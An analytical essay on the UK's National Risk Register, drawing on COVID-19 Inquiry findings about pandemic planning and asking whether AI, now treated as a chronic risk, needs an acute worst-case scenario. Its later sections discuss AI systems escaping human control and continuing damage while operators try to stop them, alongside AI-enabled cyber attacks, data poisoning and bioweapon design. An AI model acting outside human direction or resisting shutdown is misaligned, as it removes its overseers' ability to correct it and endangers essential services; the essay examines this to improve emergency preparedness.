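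The Inquiry rejected some witnesses' claim that COVID-19 was a "black swan", an event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. SARS in 2002 and 2003, and later MERS, a related disease, had already shown that dangerous new coronaviruses could emerge. The expert committee that advised on the smaller scenario called an outbreak of that kind "likely", and warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond it. The health department then used this likely outbreak as its reasonable worst case. Treating the last event as an upper limit is especially dangerous for hazards with little history, such as AI.

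From 2016 to 2020, Katharine Hammond ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that produced the assessments. She told the Inquiry that it was not reasonable to plan for everything, and that her unit did not have the capacity for multiple pandemic scenarios. That is a serious objection to writing five versions of every risk on the list, but a weaker one to writing one more version of the top risk, especially if that version would need different preparations.

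Officials also presented the likelihood of the influenza scenario misleadingly. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, he received a briefing note that listed a 3% annual chance of a pandemic, based on three pandemics in the twentieth century, alongside a reasonable worst case of 750,000 deaths. But the 3% was the chance of any influenza pandemic, and of the three, only the 1918–19 pandemic was comparably severe. Hine gives its worldwide death toll as 20 million to 40 million, compared with 1 million to 4 million for the other two together. On that record, the chance of a pandemic as bad as the scenario was nearer 1% a year, although an estimate based on one event in a century is very uncertain.

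### Scenarios without preparation

The UK had not fully prepared for the scenarios it already had, so a better scenario would not have been enough. In 2010 Hine pointed out that coping with 750,000 additional deaths might need more investment. She thought it would be unsatisfactory for the national plan to imply that responders could handle many thousands more deaths than they were equipped for. She asked ministers to decide by that December how many deaths the country should plan for, and to make sure responders had plans for that number.

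The smaller scenario had an even weaker basis. Between 2008 and 2019, government risk assessments repeatedly referred to a national contingency plan for SARS. When the Inquiry asked for it, it obtained only an interim plan that the Health Protection Agency had written for its own response in 2003 and a 2014 plan for MERS that Public Health England had marked as an internal document. The Inquiry was not satisfied that a UK-wide plan had ever existed. Readers of the assessments would have thought that the government had dealt with the problem.

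The devolved governments largely copied the UK's method, along with its weaknesses. In its only national risk assessment, published in 2018, the Scottish Government replaced the UK population figures with Scottish ones but did not properly analyse what might make Scotland's population more or less vulnerable. The Welsh Government's scores suggested that it had become better able to limit the effects of a pandemic. Andrew Goodall, who later became its most senior official, told the Inquiry that the entries were too general and had probably given "some inappropriate assurance".

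By early 2020, the four governments no longer lacked a suitable scenario. They all knew that, in the reasonable worst case, up to 80% of the population would catch the new virus. Yet Baroness Hallett, who chairs the Inquiry, called February 2020 a "lost month", Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reported. She blamed this partly on misleading assurances that the UK was ready for a pandemic.

### Planning for deaths instead of preventing them

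Like today's pandemic entry, the influenza scenario was unmitigated. Officials left out countermeasures because they could not predict how well these would work against an unknown virus. But the Inquiry found that planners had come to treat the illness and deaths in the scenario as inevitable. They prepared for the consequences of a pandemic but gave little thought to stopping its spread.

Hancock called this a failure of "doctrine". Sir Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England since 2019, partly agreed. He thought the government had not considered carefully enough how to stop a pandemic, but that it was sensible to have a practical plan for when everything else failed. The smaller scenario had the opposite fault, because it assumed that basic contact tracing would succeed. Neither scenario encouraged planners to ask how much the outcome would depend on what the government did.

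Planners had some grounds for pessimism. According to Hine, the scientific evidence behind the UK's influenza plans suggested that even highly disruptive border controls would delay a pandemic by only a few weeks, even if they were more than 90% effective. But a delay of a few weeks can be valuable if the country uses it to expand testing, and evidence about border controls is a poor guide to what testing and isolation could achieve inside the country.

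The government's chief scientific adviser had raised the problem years earlier. In October 2013 Sir Mark Walport told the prime minister, David Cameron, in a letter that departments used the national assessment fairly effectively to handle emergencies and clear up afterwards, but only "variably" to make decisions about prevention. He raised the point twice more in 2014. In 2017 the board that oversaw the next assessment welcomed the idea of supporting prevention, but did not want this to make the document less agile.

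The assessments left out countermeasures and therefore their side effects. The Inquiry describes how restrictions can protect health but damage the economy, so that the government borrows to pay for emergency support and may later be unable to provide enough healthcare. Officials did not examine such chains of events in advance because the assessments mainly covered single emergencies. Even a successful measure can do enough harm that planners should compare it with the alternatives before they need it.

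### The reviews and the government's reforms

In January 2021 the Cabinet Office commissioned the first external review of its method. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, a public report on the lessons from that review, recommends considering a range of scenarios. One of its examples is a set of four scenarios from the operator of Britain's electricity system for how energy supply and demand could change by 2050, which differ in how fast the country cuts carbon emissions and how much society changes. Planners can look for investments that would make sense in all four, or that they would regret least if the choice turned out to be wrong. A single worst case can help planners decide how large a stockpile should be, but it does not show whether the stockpile would be useless in a different version of the event.

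The Royal Academy of Engineering also advised officials to pay less attention to likelihood and more to impact and preparedness, and the Inquiry agreed. This makes sense when the evidence is poor, because an unreliable low percentage can lead ministers to neglect a catastrophe. But no country can prepare fully for every catastrophe, so officials still need some idea of which ones are more likely.

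A House of Lords committee report on the wider system, *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), criticised the secrecy around the government's assessments and called for an office for preparedness and resilience under a government chief risk officer. The government did not go that far, but it later appointed a Head of Resilience in the Cabinet Office and published much more of the classified assessment.

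The COVID-19 Inquiry recommended a larger change to the method in its July 2024 report. It said the UK's governments should move away from relying on single reasonable worst cases, assess a wider range of scenarios, consider prevention, analyse how different risks could combine, and take account of what the country is able to do. Planning for multiple scenarios is the first of ten lessons in the Inquiry's second report, as an extract in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) shows.

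The government had already made some changes by then. In the 2023 register, it began assessing accidents and natural hazards over five years instead of two, and replaced the influenza scenario with a more general pandemic scenario. It also added an analysis of linked risks to the classified assessment that year. The 2025 register draws on continuing updates, which should make it easier to add a new threat before the next full review. The 2026 edition includes eight linked scenarios, which give planners more than one version of some hazards.

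In its reply to the Inquiry, the UK government (2025) accepted that planning should not depend on a single scenario, and said its guidance already required departments to generate several. But it defended the reasonable worst case as the right benchmark for generic capabilities. Its argument works for hospital beds and emergency shelter, but not for specialised supplies such as influenza drugs.

The UK government's pandemic plans now reflect this difference. It promised a response plan for respiratory diseases, followed by plans for each of the other main routes of transmission. It also promised large national exercises every year, including a pandemic exercise in 2025, which should help reveal plans that have been written but not put into practice.

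Other reforms are incomplete. The government said that by 2026 it would pilot an approach based on how prepared the country is for each risk instead of how likely it is, but the public register for 2026 still plots risks by likelihood and impact. The government also promised to state more clearly what each scenario assumes about prevention and the response. The main pandemic scenario remains unmitigated, although the UK Health Security Agency's more detailed assessment of health hazards also includes scenarios in which countermeasures reduce the harm.

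## How did AI enter the UK registers?

AI entered the UK's registers both as a chronic risk, which the government assesses in a separate document, and as something that can make acute risks, such as cyber attacks, more likely or more harmful. Neither the 2023 nor the 2026 register has a reasonable worst-case scenario for AI itself.

### The 2023 register

The UK government published the 2023 register a few months before it hosted the first global summit on AI safety. In the foreword, Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, wrote that technologies such as AI were transforming the world and brought risks as well as opportunities. In the section on chronic risks, the government described AI as another risk it was examining. It said AI could, for example, increase harmful misinformation and disinformation or, "if handled improperly", reduce economic competitiveness. The warning about competitiveness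 may be as much about failing to benefit from AI as about AI itself.

The register also has a short text on each of four chronic risks: climate change, antimicrobial resistance, organised crime and AI. The first three include measurements. The UK had warmed by 1.2°C since the pre-industrial period, resistant infections caused about 7,600 deaths a year in the UK, and organised crime cost the country at least £37 billion a year. The text on AI has no comparable figure. The government wrote that AI's effects were uncertain and that there were "a range of potential risks", which it did not name. Most of the text describes policy, including a national AI strategy from 2021, the coming summit, and a promise to set up a central team to identify and monitor AI risks. It also mentions the Foundation Models Taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute, but only as a way to speed up the benefits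 of AI.

None of the 89 risks in the 2023 register is an AI risk, so the register has no AI scenario, no likelihood or impact score for one, and no list of the capabilities responders would need. A county's emergency planner could use the pandemic entry to estimate how many hospital beds the county might need, but could learn from the text on AI only that the government was concerned about it.

At that point the government wrote that advances in AI had implications "spanning chronic and acute risks", so a later edition could still include an AI scenario. It also promised a new process for assessing chronic risks. The 2025 register again had a section on chronic risks, and the results of the new process came out six months later.

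### The method of the Chronic Risks Analysis

The Cabinet Office wrote the *Chronic Risks Analysis* with the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence and long-term trends. The UK government describes the analysis as its "first bespoke risk assessment for medium to long term risks". It covers 26 risks, ranging from terrorism to plant pests. One of them, the use of end-to-end encryption, has no published assessment because the government was still reviewing it.

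The analysis does not use the register's likelihood and impact scores. The UK government says the "systemic and enduring nature" of chronic risks makes the usual probabilistic assessments less effective. It doesn't explain why, but one difficulty is that a likelihood score doesn't show how much worse an existing problem will become. Criminals already use AI to commit fraud, for example, so the chance of at least one AI-assisted fraud in the next five years is practically 100%. Impact is also hard to score, because officials would have to decide how much of the damage from every fraud, cyber attack and job loss to attribute to AI.

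These are good reasons not to copy the register's method, but the government could still estimate some probabilities, such as the chance that annual losses from AI-assisted fraud will exceed £5 billion by 2030. The reasons also don't apply to a discrete event that AI might cause, such as a power grid failure, which either happens within five years or does not.

Officials worked in three stages instead of scoring the risks. They first reviewed the literature on each risk and asked academics and other departments to challenge their findings. They then considered how each risk might develop, using existing government scenarios or, where there were none, holding workshops. Finally, they mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another.

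The government also explains how other organisations can use this approach. A group picks several chronic risks, perhaps at random so that people notice unexpected connections, and writes short scenarios in which the risks combine. In the government's example, criminals use AI to design ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Companies try to hire more security staff, but too few people have the right skills, so many remain exposed. The group keeps its most challenging scenario and works out the consequences over periods that can extend to 20 years or more. It then decides what to change now and what it can keep doing regardless, and chooses its three most important measures.

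A workshop like this can reveal a problem nobody had considered, such as the shortage of security staff in the example. But it won't produce the numbers that planners get from a reasonable worst case, because it explores several possible futures instead of describing one event in enough detail to estimate casualties.

The two methods also treat improbable events differently. The owner of an acute risk excludes highly unlikely versions of it, while a workshop is supposed to start with a session in which "nothing is rejected as too improbable". Yet the government warns groups against "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives", and suggests that someone ask about the upside or downside if a discussion moves towards either extreme. This is sensible advice for a company planning its workforce, but it could lead a group to drop a catastrophic AI scenario because it sounds too gloomy rather than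 because the evidence is weak.

Without scores, the government cannot rank the 26 risks by the harm they might do, so it counts the connections between them. Challenges to international institutions, such as the United Nations, directly affect the most other risks and vulnerabilities. Hostile activity by foreign states has the most connections in total, and terrorism, cyber security and climate change tie for second. The government does not single out AI in this ranking, but that is weak evidence about how much AI matters, because the count gives a connection that could kill thousands of people the same weight as one that would cause minor inconvenience.

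### The AI entry

The AI entry is four pages long and focuses on frontier AI, which the UK government describes as highly capable models that can perform a wide range of tasks. The government is concerned that AI could advance faster than safety measures, that people could misuse it, and that it could disrupt society and the economy.

As evidence of rapid progress, the government reports that the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months, or increases 8- to 16-fold a year. It planned to publish its next analysis before the end of the current Parliament, which could last until mid-2029. If the doubling continued for the four years until then, even at the slower rate, training would use about 4,000 times as much computing power. An assessment of AI can therefore go out of date much faster than one of an ageing population.

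Some of the evidence was already old when the government published the entry. Eight of the entry's 14 footnotes cite work from 2023 or earlier. Its examples of what AI can do are generating content, passing exams and creating images from written prompts. That was a fair summary in 2023, but it leaves out AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision. The separate entry on cyber security uses a forecast for a period that has now ended. In 2024 the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's technical authority on the subject, predicted that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years.

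The entry covers a wide range of current harms. AI systems can make unfair decisions because of biases in their training data, and attackers can insert harmful data to distort a system's output. Criminals can use AI for fraud, cyber attacks, disinformation and the production of child sexual abuse material. The government also mentions privacy, copyright, energy use and the concentration of market power in a few technology companies. It thinks frontier AI could lead businesses to combine AI with human work more than to automate jobs fully, but that automation could still reduce employment and therefore income tax revenue.

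Under "vulnerabilities", the government says that biased systems could be particularly harmful to groups that already face discrimination, and that people in repetitive jobs, such as some in finance and insurance, are especially likely to see AI take over their tasks. It also says that AI may increase the risk of cyber attacks and make it easier for new attackers to start.

The three examples of mitigations are all institutions or programmes. The AI Security Institute tests advanced AI systems and advises the government on their risks. The NHS AI Lab brings together health services, academics and technology companies. The Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government announced in 2024, connects universities, intelligence agencies and industry. All three may reduce the risk, but none is a plan for responding to an AI emergency.

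The government thinks that, in the short term, AI-enabled disinformation could reduce trust in government, the media and technology companies, especially among people who have lost their jobs to AI. Easier access to AI, particularly to open-source models that anyone can download, could also make less skilled attackers more dangerous. Over the longer term, the government is unsure how many jobs AI will displace or create. It also thinks countries could enter an AI arms race as they seek economic and military advantages, which would make it harder for them to agree on how to manage misuse.

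A diagram at the end of the entry connects AI to seven other risks. Five are chronic: organised crime, fraud, disinformation, harm to vulnerable people, and the dominance of global technology companies. The other two, cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks, are acute risks from the main register. AI could make cyber attacks more sophisticated and help someone design a biological weapon.

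The government returns to biological weapons in two other parts of the document. In the entry on engineering biology, it warns that AI-enabled scientific tools could help people create new pathogens and toxins. In the entry on biological data, it suggests that future AI could find patterns in the data that someone could use to make a pathogen more dangerous. Officials considered the threat but did not estimate how likely it was or how many people it might kill.

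### What the AI entry leaves out

The AI entry does not mention loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily regain control. In its examples of misuse, a person or group directs the AI. In its other examples, such as biased decisions and job losses, the harm comes from AI that people have chosen to use and could stop using. The entry comes closest to loss of control when it raises the concern that AI could outpace safety measures, but it does not describe what would happen in that case.

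It also leaves out accidents in which a faulty AI system disrupts an essential service, such as electricity or emergency healthcare. Such an accident could happen if an operator relied on AI to control equipment and the AI made a serious mistake. It would not require an especially capable system or malicious intent.

The main register leaves AI to the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers gradual harm, so a sudden emergency caused by AI itself has no clear place in either document. The government could reasonably answer that sudden events do not belong in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, but that would be a good defence only if the main register included them. The classified assessment may contain more.

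The entry refers readers to the *National Security Strategy* of 2025 for "serious and novel security risks" from AI, so the government was aware of threats beyond those in its list. The omission matters mainly because the document is also meant for planners outside government. A company that followed the workshop instructions and used only the AI entry would consider AI-assisted criminals and job losses, but would have little reason to plan for an AI system that its own staff could not stop.

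### The new digital entries of 2026

The UK government's guide to the 2026 register lists three of the new entries under the heading "technology and AI". Two concern data infrastructure, and the third is "digital resilience failure". The government says it added them because advances in technology and AI have made the country dependent on vulnerable systems. The IT outage of July 2024 is a good example of this dependence, though it was caused by a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software, not by AI.

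The table shows the scores for these three entries and for new cyber attack scenarios on water and police systems. The attack scores come from Infosecurity Magazine, and the scores for the two accidental failures come from the matrix in the government's guide. The likelihoods cover two years for attacks and five years for accidents.

| Entry | Scenario | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack on data infrastructure | Attackers disrupt one or more shared data centres and steal information | 5–25% | Moderate |
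| Cyber attack on water infrastructure | Destructive software stops a water company from seeing or controlling its systems | 5–25% | Moderate |
| Cyber attack on police systems | Police lose access to important information, which disrupts investigations and prosecutions | 5–25% | Moderate |
| Disruption of data infrastructure | An accidental failure disrupts data infrastructure nationally | 5–25% | Significant |
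| Digital resilience failure | A widespread outage affects communications, transport, emergency services and finance | 5–25% | Significant |

The consequences could last much longer than the attacks. Initial recovery from an attack on a data centre could take several days to several weeks, but restoring the lost information could take years. A water company could need several months to recover from a major attack.

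The two accidental failures have a higher impact score than the attacks, which is plausible because the attacks hit particular data centres, a water company or the police, while the accidental failures could affect most of the country at once. The scenarios do not name AI as the cause, but if an AI system caused a similar outage, responders could use many of the same plans to keep essential services running.

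Sources differ slightly on which risks the government added in 2026. Defence Online and Infosecurity Magazine include the attack on police systems. The government's guide names seven new risks but not this one, which would be an eighth. Seven fits the totals better, because the 2025 register had 89 risks, and removing one and adding seven gives the 2026 total of 95. The police scenario may be part of another entry, such as disruption of the criminal justice system, or another change to the list may have offset it.

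Another new entry, on interference in democratic processes, is relevant to AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it covers attacks on election infrastructure, intimidation of candidates and voters, leaks of hacked information, and "deterioration of the online information space". In 2023, the government gave disinformation as one of its two examples of harm from AI. The register now has an acute scenario that could involve AI-generated disinformation, for example if a foreign state used it to mislead voters shortly before an election.

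### AI as a factor in other risks

When the government published the 2026 register, Darren Jones, the chief secretary to the prime minister, told Parliament that AI gave criminals new ways to carry out cyber attacks but also offered "huge opportunities for our economy and security". In its guide, the government adds that it continues to monitor how AI affects the other risks in the register.

The rule that owners of acute risks must take account of chronic ones could matter more than any of the new entries. At every update of the register and the classified assessment, owners must provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, "manifest in, interact with and exacerbate acute events". In 2023 the government had only said that chronic risks could make acute ones more likely and more serious. Now the owner of every acute risk has to consider AI, even if the risk has no obvious connection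 with it.

AI's effect on a score depends on the scenario. In the cyber attack on a water company, AI may not change whether a hostile group wants to attack, but it could make the group more capable. The effect on the company's vulnerability is less clear. In the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, the UK government suggests that AI could strengthen cyber defences, but businesses might adopt these defences unevenly, leaving some exposed. The likelihood of a successful attack could therefore rise for a small water company and fall for a large one.

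AI's effect on the likelihood score also depends on which attackers it helps and how. If it mainly helps unskilled criminals carry out minor attacks, the number of those attacks could rise sharply while the chance of a sophisticated attack on a data centre barely changes. The likelihood score for the reasonable worst case would then stay about the same, even though businesses would suffer far more attacks. If AI instead lets unskilled criminals do what only experts could do before, the worst case becomes more likely.

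Even a large effect may not show on the matrix. Suppose AI doubled the chance of each of ten attacks from 6% to 12%. The expected number of attacks over the period would rise from 0.6 to 1.2, but every scenario would stay in the 5–25% band, so the matrix would not change.

Something like this may have happened with cyber attacks on infrastructure, which the government plots as a group. The group has a moderate impact and a likelihood of 5–25% in both the 2023 and 2026 matrices. AI may still have made a difference in those three years, because the group's position is an average, the scenarios in it may have changed, and better defences may have cancelled out some of the attackers' gains. To find out how much officials think AI has changed the risk, a reader would need the evidence that risk owners submit under the new rule, but the guide includes no commitment to publish that evidence.

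The rule also depends on how well the government has described the chronic risk, because owners should consider chronic risks "as set out in the Chronic Risks Analysis". The AI entry there is about misuse and gradual disruption, so the owner of the national power failure scenario would have good reason to ask whether AI could help a hostile state attack the grid. But nothing in the entry would prompt the owner to ask whether an AI system installed by the grid's operator could cause the failure by itself.

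## Should AI have a worst-case scenario of its own?

The dispute over the "chronic" label is about whether planners need a separate scenario for a sudden emergency caused by an AI system or can rely on existing entries.

### The requests and the government's answer

In 2023 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, listed AI first among ten areas for improvement in its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023*. It pointed out that the government had accepted that AI had both chronic and acute effects, but had left it out of the acute risks. As examples of acute harm, CLTR said that AI could worsen accidents, cyber attacks and disinformation. These examples do not quite justify a separate AI entry, because the government could deal with them by revising the entries on accidents and cyber attacks. The 2026 rule that risk owners must consider chronic risks partly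 does this.

In February 2026, Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked more specifically whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, did not say whether it would in his reply of 25 February, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He wrote that the government kept every risk under review and that AI was already in the 2025 register as a chronic risk and in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had its own AI risk register, which covered "the full spectrum of AI risks" and included loss-of-control scenarios.

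The next edition came out in July without such a scenario. But Jarvis had also revealed that officials considered loss of control plausible enough to write scenarios about it. He did not describe the scenarios, give their likelihood or explain whether emergency planners use them. DSIT was also asked whether the risk modelling for frontier AI was adequate. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister there, described the work of the AI Security Institute in a March reply recorded by Parallel Parliament, but did not say whether the modelling was adequate.

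In April 2026 four MPs wrote to two committee chairs and a senior minister about a different concern, the UK's lack of "digital sovereignty" (broadly, its dependence on technology that other countries control). Berry (2026) explains in *Calling for changes to the national risk register* that they wanted some of the resulting risks on the register. A foreign supplier could cause an emergency by cutting off a vital service, but this wouldn't require an AI system to escape anyone's control. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Colgrain spoke more generally in a House of Lords debate that January about the threat that an unregulated technology posed to national security.

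Researchers have concentrated more on loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, offer policymakers tools for preparing for it now. They note that a Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already address it. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argues that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority. A 5% chance over five years would put the risk in the same likelihood band as the UK's pandemic scenario. However, the 5% figure is a threshold for concern, not an estimate, so a risk owner could not simply plot it on the matrix.

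### What an entry would add

An acute entry comes with an owner, a scored scenario and a list of capabilities that responders would need. Planners can turn the scenario into planning assumptions and test them in exercises. Without an entry, a water company has no starting figure for how many days it might have to run its pumps by hand after an AI failure.

Ownership of the risk could matter even more. If an AI system disrupted the power grid, the energy department, DSIT, the Cabinet Office and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) would all have some claim to lead the response. If AI had its own entry, the government would have to choose one of them in advance. In its response to the 2023 register, CLTR also asked the government to assign each risk to a department or team, especially when a risk involves several of them.

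An entry does not guarantee any of this preparation, though. Before 2020 the classified assessment had a scenario for a new infectious disease, yet the Covid-19 Inquiry doubted that the accompanying national plan had ever existed. The government can also prepare without an entry. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the government announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and the other to build a government team or system for responding to incidents with AI agents. A public entry would therefore mainly benefit people outside central government, who cannot prepare for a scenario they have never seen.

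The classified assessment may already contain a worst-case scenario for AI. The public register would not necessarily show it, and a minister would be unlikely to reveal it in a written answer. If it exists, local resilience forums may already be using it, but companies and households would still have nothing to plan from. The argument would then be about whether to publish it.

### A cause or an event?

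The main argument for the chronic label is that AI is a cause of emergencies rather than a type of emergency. The register mostly lists events, such as a flood or a power grid failure, and AI could contribute to dozens of them. The government treats climate change the same way, listing it as a chronic risk while the floods and heatwaves it makes worse have their own acute entries.

This reasoning works well for deliberate attacks. In November 2026 the NCSC said the UK should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). The register also uses a two-year period to assess attacks. The owners of the cyber entries can use the warning to revise their estimates of what attackers can do, without needing a new AI entry.

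A cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions later that month supports the same conclusion. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told MPs that the attack's speed and nature indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. The government took services offline as a precaution and benefit payments continued, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. One would expect the same steps after any serious cyber attack. Burnham said the government was "prepared for this scenario", but investigators had not finished their work and he had an obvious interest in sounding reassuring.

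The comparison with climate change does not hold when an AI system acts outside human direction. Floods happened long before the climate began to warm, so the flood entry would exist anyway. No existing entry describes an AI system that keeps doing damage while its operators try to stop it. The cyber entries assume a human attacker, and the accidental ones describe faults that do not resist repair. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) similarly distinguishes between the existing risks that frontier AI amplifies and the new kinds of challenges it creates. The government's rule for risk owners covers the amplified risks but largely misses the new challenges.

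The government also defines some entries partly by their cause. The 2026 register has one scenario for a cyber attack on data infrastructure and another for an accidental failure of it, although many of the same services could stop in both. The cause affects the response, since only an attack requires the police and intelligence agencies to pursue a culprit. On that basis, an uncontrolled AI system could justify a third scenario.

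A separate AI scenario would have to be narrow. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. The UK could do the same by putting a sudden failure of control in the acute register and leaving a slow transfer of decisions from people to machines in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. It already divides infectious disease this way, listing pandemics as an acute risk and antimicrobial resistance as a chronic one.

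### Counting the same harm twice

A separate entry for AI could make the total risk look larger than it is. Suppose a national power failure has a 1% chance of happening within five years, and faulty AI accounts for a tenth of that. If a new AI entry listed the failures caused by AI at 0.1%, anyone who added the two entries would get 1.1%, although the true chance was still 1%.

This would be a mistake in a calculation of expected loss. It matters much less in the register, because the government plots each risk separately and does not add them up. Planners also do not need to buy everything twice. If the power failure and the AI scenario would each leave 500 hospitals and pumping stations without electricity, the country needs generators for only 500 sites, unless both events could happen at the same time.

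The current entries already overlap. The river flood scenario, for example, includes long power cuts, which also have their own entries. An entry called simply "artificial intelligence" would overlap far more, with fraud, disinformation, terrorism and most of the cyber scenarios. A scenario about a sudden loss of control in one sector would overlap with only a few entries, which its owner could list.

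### Would the existing plans be enough?

If an AI system shut down a water treatment works, people would need bottled water, just as they would after a burst main or a cyber attack. Planning for the consequences that different emergencies share therefore covers much of what an AI emergency would require. An AI scenario that ended in an ordinary power cut might not qualify for a risk register, because it would add no new consequences.

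But the government itself has given a reason to doubt that general plans are enough. In *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 12 October 2026), officials warn that a major incident with AI agents could develop faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments normally prepare for, and they expect the response to require "new expertise and capabilities". The NCSC and the AI Security Institute are working on what that response should look like. The government's practice is to write a separate scenario when a variation of a risk needs very different planning.

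COVID-19 exposed the same limit, since the influenza plans helped with hospital beds but not with mass testing. In an AI emergency, generators and bottled water would help regardless of what caused the disruption. But somebody would also need a way to find where the AI system was running, and the technical means and legal authority to stop it, none of which would come from preparing for floods.

An AI system that spread through several networks could also disrupt several services at once. In November 2026 a House of Lords committee criticised the UK's resilience plans for dealing with one emergency at a time. The National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* warns of crises that happen together or set one another off. The committee's examples, according to LondonLovesBusiness' *‘Britain is dangerously exposed’*, combined an AI-driven cyber attack with interrupted water supplies, a biological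 hazard and collapsing infrastructure. Adding another entry to the register would do little to prepare for such combinations. The National Resilience Committee's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) proposes regular stress tests across sectors, which would probably do more and could include an AI system before the register changes.

### Could officials write a credible scenario?

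Experts disagree about what the risks from AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them, according to *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026). In a letter that Burnham read to MPs on 30 November, the AI Security Institute said that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, but that the institute remained "highly uncertain" about this. Officials could reasonably hesitate to write a scenario on such thin evidence.

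Pandemics have a much longer record than AI, but there is still disagreement about what their worst case should be. CLTR complained that the 2023 figures still came from influenza planning in 2011, even though the government's own modelling group had warned in 2018 that a higher death rate "cannot be ruled out". The think tank wanted officials to supplement past data with an assessment of what is feasible. If officials need that kind of judgement for pandemics, relying on it is not enough reason to reject an AI scenario.

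Cyber attacks are a closer comparison. Officials score an attack by judging capability, vulnerability and intent, and the first two have rough equivalents for an uncontrolled AI system. The AI Security Institute measures capability, and Narayan told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Officials could assess a power station's vulnerability much as they do now. Intent is harder to replace, because officials would need to know how often a capable system acts against its instructions in ordinary use, but the AI agent incidents of 2026 all arose in testing or development.

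The likelihood of an AI scenario is harder to estimate than the story is to write. DSIT already has scenarios, and *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Aldane, 2026) describes five more that the Government Office for Science published in July 2026. These five are meant for testing policies against different plausible futures, so they don't replace an emergency scenario with a casualty estimate. A risk owner could turn a suitable story into an acute scenario and publish a very wide range for its likelihood, as the government already does for a digital outage. Such a wide range is almost useless for ranking risks, but a water company can still use the scenario to check whether its pumps work without the control software.

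A poorly chosen scenario could be worse than none. If officials treated the AI incidents of 2026 as an upper limit, they would repeat the mistake they made with new infectious diseases before COVID-19. Narayan said that existing security measures and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented those incidents, so a scenario modelled on them might lead officials to think ordinary precautions are enough. That risk is a good reason to write the scenario carefully and give it a low confidence rating, but a weaker reason to leave it out, because planners would then have to guess at the danger or ignore it.

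There is therefore a good case for an acute scenario about a sudden loss of control over AI, but a weak case for a general entry on AI.

### What the government has done since September 2026

Ministers have said much more about AI emergencies since the register came out but have not added one to it. In his statement of 7 September, Narayan, by then minister for AI, warned that AI could threaten public safety and national security if it advanced faster than the means of controlling it. He promised to consider clearer protections against autonomous systems in the UK's cyber security rules, but did not mention the register.

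The October measures went further, at least in what they promised. The Cabinet Office said the government would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI risks, including loss of control, and would look at ways to identify and report near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected that the package contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*).

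Near-miss reports could eventually provide some of the missing evidence on how often AI systems exceed their instructions. But Polo also warned that the duty to report might fall only on the operators of essential services. The reports would then leave out incidents inside AI companies, where the first signs of a problem may well appear.

Parliament has pressed for faster action. In mid-October Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, said senior officials had admitted that the government had not decided how or when to act, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee published its first report on 18 November. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in the UK's protections, including the lack of agreed limits on acceptable harm and of any duty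 to report incidents, but none of the ten concerns the National Risk Register.

The committee mainly wants to prevent dangerous AI from reaching the public. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, it recommends a new law and a regulator that could pause risky training or block a release. These powers could make an AI emergency less likely, but a hospital would still need to know what to do if one happened.

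Giving evidence on 30 November, Burnham told MPs that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted cyber attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The committee could decide which department should lead in an AI emergency, but creating it does not change the register.

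On 1 December, ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported that the government would publish a National Cyber Action Plan the following week. AI was therefore still classed as a chronic risk at the start of December, although the government could change that without waiting for another large review.

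## What would a reasonable worst case for AI contain?

Officials writing an acute entry for AI would have plenty of material. Governments, research institutes and think tanks have written scenarios for AI emergencies and tested some of them with officials. Most of this work describes what might happen without estimating how likely it is or how many people it would harm, and a register entry needs both estimates.

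### The scenarios that already exist

The UK government's oldest public set of AI scenarios is in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024). Officials wrote it for the AI safety summit of November 2023 and published it in April 2025. They picked five uncertainties, such as how capable and how safe AI would be in 2030, and took two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They removed the implausible ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five most informative.

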